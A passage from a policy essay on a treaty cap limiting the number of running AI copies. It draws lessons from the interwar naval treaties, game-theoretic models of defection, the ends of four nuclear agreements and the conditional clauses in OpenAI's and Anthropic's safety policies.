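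This overstates the treaty's role. Japan's withdrawal ended the limits for everyone on the same day, and the 1936 treaty that replaced them had an escape clause. The United States had also built less than it was allowed to, which the limits can't directly explain. Hoffman says that in 1936 it was more than 50,000 tons below its limit for aircraft carriers, while Japan had built up to its own.

Costlow suggests an indirect explanation. Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next conference might order the navy to scrap, and the British Admiralty found it hard to ask for more aircraft carriers while politicians hoped for further cuts. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the effects of the Depression and widespread opposition to military spending. For members of a copying cap, the main lesson may be to keep preparing to respond while they comply.

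Costlow argues more broadly that the treaty formalized choices governments had already made. From 1919, Britain budgeted on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years. Congress was already cutting naval spending, and Katō Tomosaburō wanted to abandon a fleet that Japan couldn't afford. In Costlow's view, arms control rarely creates a willingness to hold back that governments didn't already have.

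I think this is mostly right about why the countries signed, but it doesn't explain what Japan did afterwards. Japan built up to its carrier limit, expanded where there was no limit and disguised the size of its cruisers. A government that had already chosen restraint would not have pushed so hard against the rules, so Hoffman seems right that the limits held Japan back more than the United States. Japan completed no new battleships for about 15 years. Its building programmes were smallest since the First World War in 1930 and 1931, when a liberal government was enforcing the London treaty.

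How much money the treaty saved is less clear. Dingman says historians now generally agree that the naval limits reduced defence spending. Japan's naval spending had almost tripled, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, so ending the battleship race probably saved Japan a great deal. American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level, but 1918 was a war year, and Hoffman attributes the low spending to domestic politics.

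These writers also had the policy debates of their own time in mind. R Street opposes binding limits on AI, Costlow urges caution about nuclear arms control, and Hoffman wanted a naval agreement with the Soviet Union. But they largely agree on the facts, including that Japan shifted its efforts to cruisers and that American politicians were slow to fund new ships.

### Warships and AI copies

A copying cap would be harder to maintain than a cap on battleships in at least four ways.

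| | Battleships | AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hard to conceal while under construction | Invisible from outside, though large groups of chips can be found |
| Time to add more | About three years | Hours if spare chips are available |
| Value in peacetime | Expensive to maintain | Can earn money every day |
| Unit counted | Tons, defined in the same way for every navy | Copies, which differ in speed and ability |

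Battleships were hard to hide even when governments tried. While Japan was building *Yamato*'s sister ship *Musashi* at Nagasaki, it hung large curtains around the yard and put up a warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. In 1939 a British officer still saw welding lights through the screens and estimated that the ship was more than 720 feet long; it was 839. The curtains hid the ship's size and guns, but not its existence. Extra copies of an AI running in an existing data centre would give no such visible sign that they existed.

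The two-year notice period was useful because battleships were slow to build. The treaty let navies start a replacement three years before the old ship was due to retire, which suggests that a battleship took about three years to build. A country that gave notice and obeyed the rules until they expired would need about five years to complete a new one. Spare chips would let a firm or state copy an AI in hours, so a notice period in a copying cap would give rivals time to respond only if those chips stayed locked or under guard until the period ended.

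The naval limits also had a financial appeal that a cap on AI copies would lack. In 1921 the navy was the largest item in Japan's budget, and Britain's economy shrank by 9.7%. Both governments had good reason to want fewer battleships, which were expensive and earned nothing. Support for the limits weakened once governments thought that building warships would help their economies. AI copies can pay for themselves by serving customers, so a copying cap would meet economic resistance from the start.

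R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters (weights) in a model is a poor guide to what it can do. The number of copies is a poor measure for similar reasons. But computing power is more like tonnage than R Street suggests, because it depends on physical equipment that outsiders can count.

Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of strength. Fanning reports that the American delegates chose it because it was simple and usually rose with a ship's guns and armour. But designers found ways to get more fighting power from each ton. Japan designed *Yūbari* to carry the weapons of its earlier light cruisers on only 57% of their weight. The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider new technology. A limit on computing power would need review much sooner, because AI models become more efficient so quickly.

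### Lessons for a copying cap

The cruiser race shows why a cap should cover close substitutes. If a limit covered only the number of AI copies, firms and states could turn to larger or faster copies, as navies turned to cruisers. This is another reason to limit total computing power instead.

Destroying surplus capacity is also safer than switching it off. The ships that navies broke up after 1922 never returned, but the London treaty let Japan keep one battlecruiser, *Hiei*, as a training ship. Japan had to remove some of the ship's guns and armour and disable enough boilers to limit its speed to 18 knots. In 1940 the American attaché reported that Japan had restored it to the standard of its sister ships. Idle chips are even easier to bring back because they don't need to be rebuilt.

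The bargain over Pacific bases suggests a way to make unequal limits acceptable. A state with fewer chips might agree to a lower cap if the stronger state also gave up uses that would make its extra copies more dangerous, such as military planning or cyberattacks. But the promise would have to be easy to check. Japan could see whether the United States was building a naval base on Guam, but it is much harder to see what an AI copy is working on.

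The collapse of the naval limits also shows that being able to respond is not enough. The United States had the shipyards to outbuild Japan throughout the 1930s, but Japan's leaders doubted that it would use them. The same doubt could weaken a copying cap even if its members kept spare chips ready. The United States had several years to change its mind about Japan, but a state facing an AI breakout might have only a few months.

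## Why actors hedge, loosen the rules or withdraw as the stakes grow

Japan stayed in the naval treaty system for 14 years and left when its leaders thought they could do better outside it. A cap on AI copies could lose members much sooner. Each new generation of models makes an extra copy more useful, so a member that now has good reason to keep the cap might want to break it within two years.

### When the gain from cheating rises

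In the repeated game described earlier, a member keeps the cap only if δ, the weight it puts on the next round, is at least (T − C)/(T − R). Suppose better models raise T, the payoff from exceeding the cap alone, while C, the payoff from mutual compliance, stays at 2.5 and R, the payoff from a race, at 1.0.

| T | δ needed | δ needed if a breakout has a 20% chance of winning for good |
|---|---|---|
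| 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.83 | No value is high enough |

The same formula gives the highest T at which a member should still comply. The limit is 8.5 for a patient member with a δ of 0.8 and about 3.7 for an impatient one with a δ of 0.45. If T started at 3.2 and grew by 50% a year, the patient member would stay for almost two and a half years and the impatient one for less than five months.

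A member that expects another to cheat later may cheat first. If A knows that B will exceed the cap in round 30, A does better by exceeding it in that round too. Neither then has any future cooperation to lose by cheating in round 29, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The argument is weaker when nobody knows the date in advance, as is usual with AI. But a forecast that everyone believed could undermine cooperation nearly as much as a known date.

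Holding C and R fixed is pessimistic if better AI also raises the value of cooperation. In Gan's formula, countries that keep an agreement still share strategic control, so all the payoffs rise when control becomes more valuable. If the value of control rises from 4 to 10, T becomes 8, C 5.2 and R 2.8, and the δ needed is 0.54. The δ needed never passes 0.70, however valuable control becomes. The table fits a different case, in which better models mainly help an actor with far more copies than anyone else, perhaps because those copies can improve their own successors.

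The two countries may become unwilling to pay for enough monitoring before they lose patience. With Gan's other figures unchanged, the most monitoring they would accept no longer deters a breakout once T passes about 3.9, even on the first day of the agreement.

### Promises that a stronger party won't keep

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why states fight when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One reason is that a state that expects to grow stronger can't bind itself to honour today's bargain.

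Suppose A and B divide the income from a territory every year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today but will have a 70% chance from next year on. War destroys 20% of the income for good, and the winner takes the rest. By attacking now, B can expect 70% of the remaining 80%, or 56% of the original income each year. If B waits, A could expect 56% from a war and will insist on at least that much, which leaves B with 44% at most.

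Even if A offered B all of this year's income to keep the peace, waiting would be worth about 5.0 years' full income to B, while attacking is worth 5.6. A permanent split of 65% for B and 35% for A would be better for both than war now, since A can expect only 24% from fighting today. But B attacks because it knows A would have no reason to accept 35% once it could get 56% by force.

If the states are very patient, Powell finds that war follows when

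Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ (delta) is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the income that war destroys. The left side is how much the shift improves A's bargaining position, and the right side is what peace saves. If war destroys 20%, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Speed matters as well as size. If A's chance rose by four points a year for ten years, A could make concessions along the way that kept B from attacking.

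The same problem can arise under a copying cap, with a breakout instead of an attack. Suppose A and B may each run 100,000 copies, and B's model is slightly better, but A is a year away from a model that does four times as much work. A could then demand a larger allowance and threaten to leave if B refused. A can promise not to, but nobody can enforce the promise, so B may prefer to break out while it still has the better model. A cap on the number of copies doesn't prevent this, because the balance of power can shift while both sides comply.

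AI companies already expect large shifts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing from 10 November 2026 about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerning AI research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A rival that believed this would have to plan for those models before they existed.

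In Gan's model, even a moderate change in expectations can shorten an agreement. If both countries expect the leader to get 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date at which the agreement is supportable moves up from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it moves up to month 2.9.

Larger allowances can also create the problem they are meant to solve. Powell considers bargains over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. Conceding them now weakens a party in the next negotiation. Small concessions need not lead to war, but one that suddenly makes the other side much more powerful can. A member might gain power this suddenly once it has enough AI copies to automate its research.

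Powell assumes that states know how power will shift, but AI developers often misjudge their next models. That uncertainty could help a cap, which might be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who would win without it. Daley thinks the United States and China are most likely to accept monitoring when neither can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A leader that expected a lasting advantage would have no incentive to take part.

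### Insurance that looks like preparation

A member that doubts the cap will last can prepare for its failure without breaking any rules. It can buy as many chips as the cap allows and leave some idle, store model weights at several sites, and rehearse a rapid expansion. It can also draft a withdrawal notice and lobby for exceptions. These are sensible precautions against cheating by others, but a member planning to cheat would take the same steps.

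Gan describes the resulting security dilemma, in which a country's efforts to protect itself provoke a response that leaves both sides worse off. The stag hunt shows how this could happen without any new evidence of bad intentions. With the payoffs given earlier, A should keep the cap if it thinks B is at least 67% likely to comply. Suppose B builds a large reserve of chips as insurance, so that A would get 0 instead of 0.4 if it complied and B didn't. A should then comply only if it is at least 77% sure of B. If A was 70% sure before and still is, it now has a reason to break the cap.

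Keeping reserves of chips as insurance also costs money for as long as the cap lasts. Powell shows that a state may choose to fight when it expects to lose more by deterring an enemy over the long term than by trying to eliminate the threat. Members that had to maintain ever larger reserves could likewise come to prefer ending the contest to continuing to guard against it.

Exceptions weaken a cap more openly. If a company may run 100,000 ordinary copies and another 50,000 for safety research, it has 50% more copies available for a breakout, and inspectors have to judge which work counts as safety research. The Montreal Protocol had a similar problem with methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. When the ban for developed countries took effect in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Those exemptions shrank over the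 next decade because the parties had to reapprove them each year. A copying cap could include the same rule.

Hedging doesn't always destroy an agreement. Before the Senate approved the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, US military chiefs asked for safeguards, including facilities for resuming those tests promptly, and President John F. Kennedy agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out many more tests underground, but neither returned to testing in the atmosphere. Resuming would have been easy to detect and would not have given either side a decisive lead, so each could tolerate the other's preparations. Spare AI chips are more threatening because using them would be harder to detect and more likely to give one side a decisive lead.

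### How four nuclear agreements ended

Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Three of the four agreements below lost a member through such a clause, and the fourth expired.

| Agreement | Clause | Notice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Article XV: extraordinary events | Six months, which the United States gave on 13 December 2001 | The United States needed defences against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states |
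| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Article X: extraordinary events | Three months required; North Korea claimed in January 2003 that one day was enough | American threats and pressure from nuclear inspectors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Article XV: extraordinary events | Six months, which the United States gave on 2 February 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
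| New START, 2010 | Article XIV: ten years, with an extension of up to five | None needed; it expired on 5 February 2026 | None needed |

The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew because it had come to value the forbidden defences more, and it did not accuse Russia of cheating. A member of a copying cap might leave for the same reason after a breakthrough in AI. Russia called the American decision a mistake but did not treat it as an immediate threat. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

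The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not give notice of withdrawal for more than four years. Russia denied the charge and said that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile of the banned type. Design work had evidently begun while the limits still applied, as it had on Japan's battleship *Yamato*.

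North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the 1993 notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Other members have never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, after gaining nuclear expertise and equipment as a member. A copying cap would face the same danger if members could acquire chips under its rules and keep them after leaving.

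New START capped the deployed long-range warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, although the treaty had no clause for suspension. Russia said it would still observe the limits, and in September 2025 it offered to do so for another year after the treaty expired, but the two governments reached no formal agreement. The limits therefore outlasted the inspections by almost six years. A cap on AI copies could hardly last that long without inspections, because satellites can't detect extra copies.

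### Company promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also written safety rules that they can relax if competitors are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

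Anthropic began with a stricter promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but a footnote let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

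Smaller changes came earlier. In the policy's first year, Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days late, as Anthropic (2026) records in its list of updates. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. In May 2025 the company stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before the standard first took effect. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard addressed didn't depend much on insiders stealing models. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but the company was changing rules it had written to restrain itself.

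Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

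Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. In effect, Anthropic was responding to a future temptation, much as Powell's states respond to a future shift in power.

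In the appendix, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop delaying if it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument, and it will match their safeguards before going ahead. If a rival only adopts a better safety measure at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

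The promises do not cover a close race with at least one careless rival, when a limit would be most useful. A company that promised to cap its copies only if it was far ahead, or if all its rivals did the same, would not cover that case either. Such a promise can still help if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to keep to the limit if the others do. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Independent inspections of every company would make its promise more useful.

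Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the rewrite as a broken promise, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the change to a conditional policy "massive". The earlier footnote shows that the policy was never fully unconditional, but Anthropic had presented the pause as its rule and the footnote as an exception, so the criticism is partly justified.

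Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that automates research. In April 2026 it clarified that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company announced in November that it had met the threshold, though the changes could have been a way to avoid crossing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

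A company can also do more than it has promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Rivals can't plan around a voluntary pause, since the company can end it at any time.

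### Treaty terms that could slow the erosion

A copying cap could include scheduled reviews, so that members adjust it before anyone has reason to leave. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard as the response window shrinks, or setting an earlier date for restarting research. But a review also gives members a chance to demand better terms, as Japan did in the 1930s. The cap should therefore continue unchanged if a review ends without agreement, unlike New START's limits, which lapsed when the two sides did nothing.

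The ceiling could also rise by a fixed rule. Suppose a cap allows 100,000 copies, members have enough chips for a million, and that stock doubles every year. If the ceiling never changes, the largest possible breakout grows from tenfold to fortyfold in two years. With an exponent of 0.5, the defector's research would go from 3.2 to 6.3 times its permitted speed. If the ceiling doubles every year too, the breakout stays at tenfold. Small, predictable increases also avoid the sudden shifts in Powell's theory. However, the world would have four times as many copies after two years, and the cap may have been meant to prevent that growth. The chip freeze discussed earlier would largely avoid this drawback.

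Longer notice removes most of the gain from leaving openly. If a departing member has to obey the limits for another year, its rivals can prepare, so it should expect the payoff from a race (R) instead of the payoff from a breakout (T). Longer notice doesn't stop secret cheating, though, and could make it more attractive by comparison. North Korea's one-day notice suggests that a determined state will ignore the notice period unless its spare chips are locked or under guard.

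Penalties for exit have to grow with the temptation to leave. Suppose a one-off penalty, P, lowers a member's gain from breaking the cap from T to T − P. If T has risen to 10, restoring the original threshold of 0.32 takes a penalty of 6.8, nearly three times what a member gets from a round of cooperation. Few governments would accept such a large penalty after leaving. They might agree to a deposit instead, such as keeping some of their chips in a data centre that other members could shut down. The draft treaty from the MIRI Technical Governance Team has a similar aim and would require a departing state to help neutralise its large chip clusters. Governments have also proposed that states leaving the NPT return nuclear equipment they received as members, but NPT members have never agreed on such a rule.

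Gan's proposal for matched safety research, which moved the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5, makes staying in the agreement more valuable rather than adding to the losses from leaving. Each percentage point cut from the risk of catastrophe under the agreement adds about two months, so reducing the risk from 10% to 5% would move the date to month 29.2. Checking the research would add to monitoring costs, but in the original illustration some benefit remains as long as the cost of each unit of monitoring rises by no more than 27%.

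Matched research has a smaller effect on the repeated game. It raises the payoff from mutual cooperation (C) from 2.5 to about 2.6. When the payoff from cheating (T) is 3.2, this lowers the weight on future payoffs (δ) needed to sustain cooperation from 0.32 to 0.27. When T is 10, the δ needed falls only from 0.83 to 0.82. Making cooperation safer can therefore help it last several months longer while the gain from cheating is moderate, but does little once that gain is very large.
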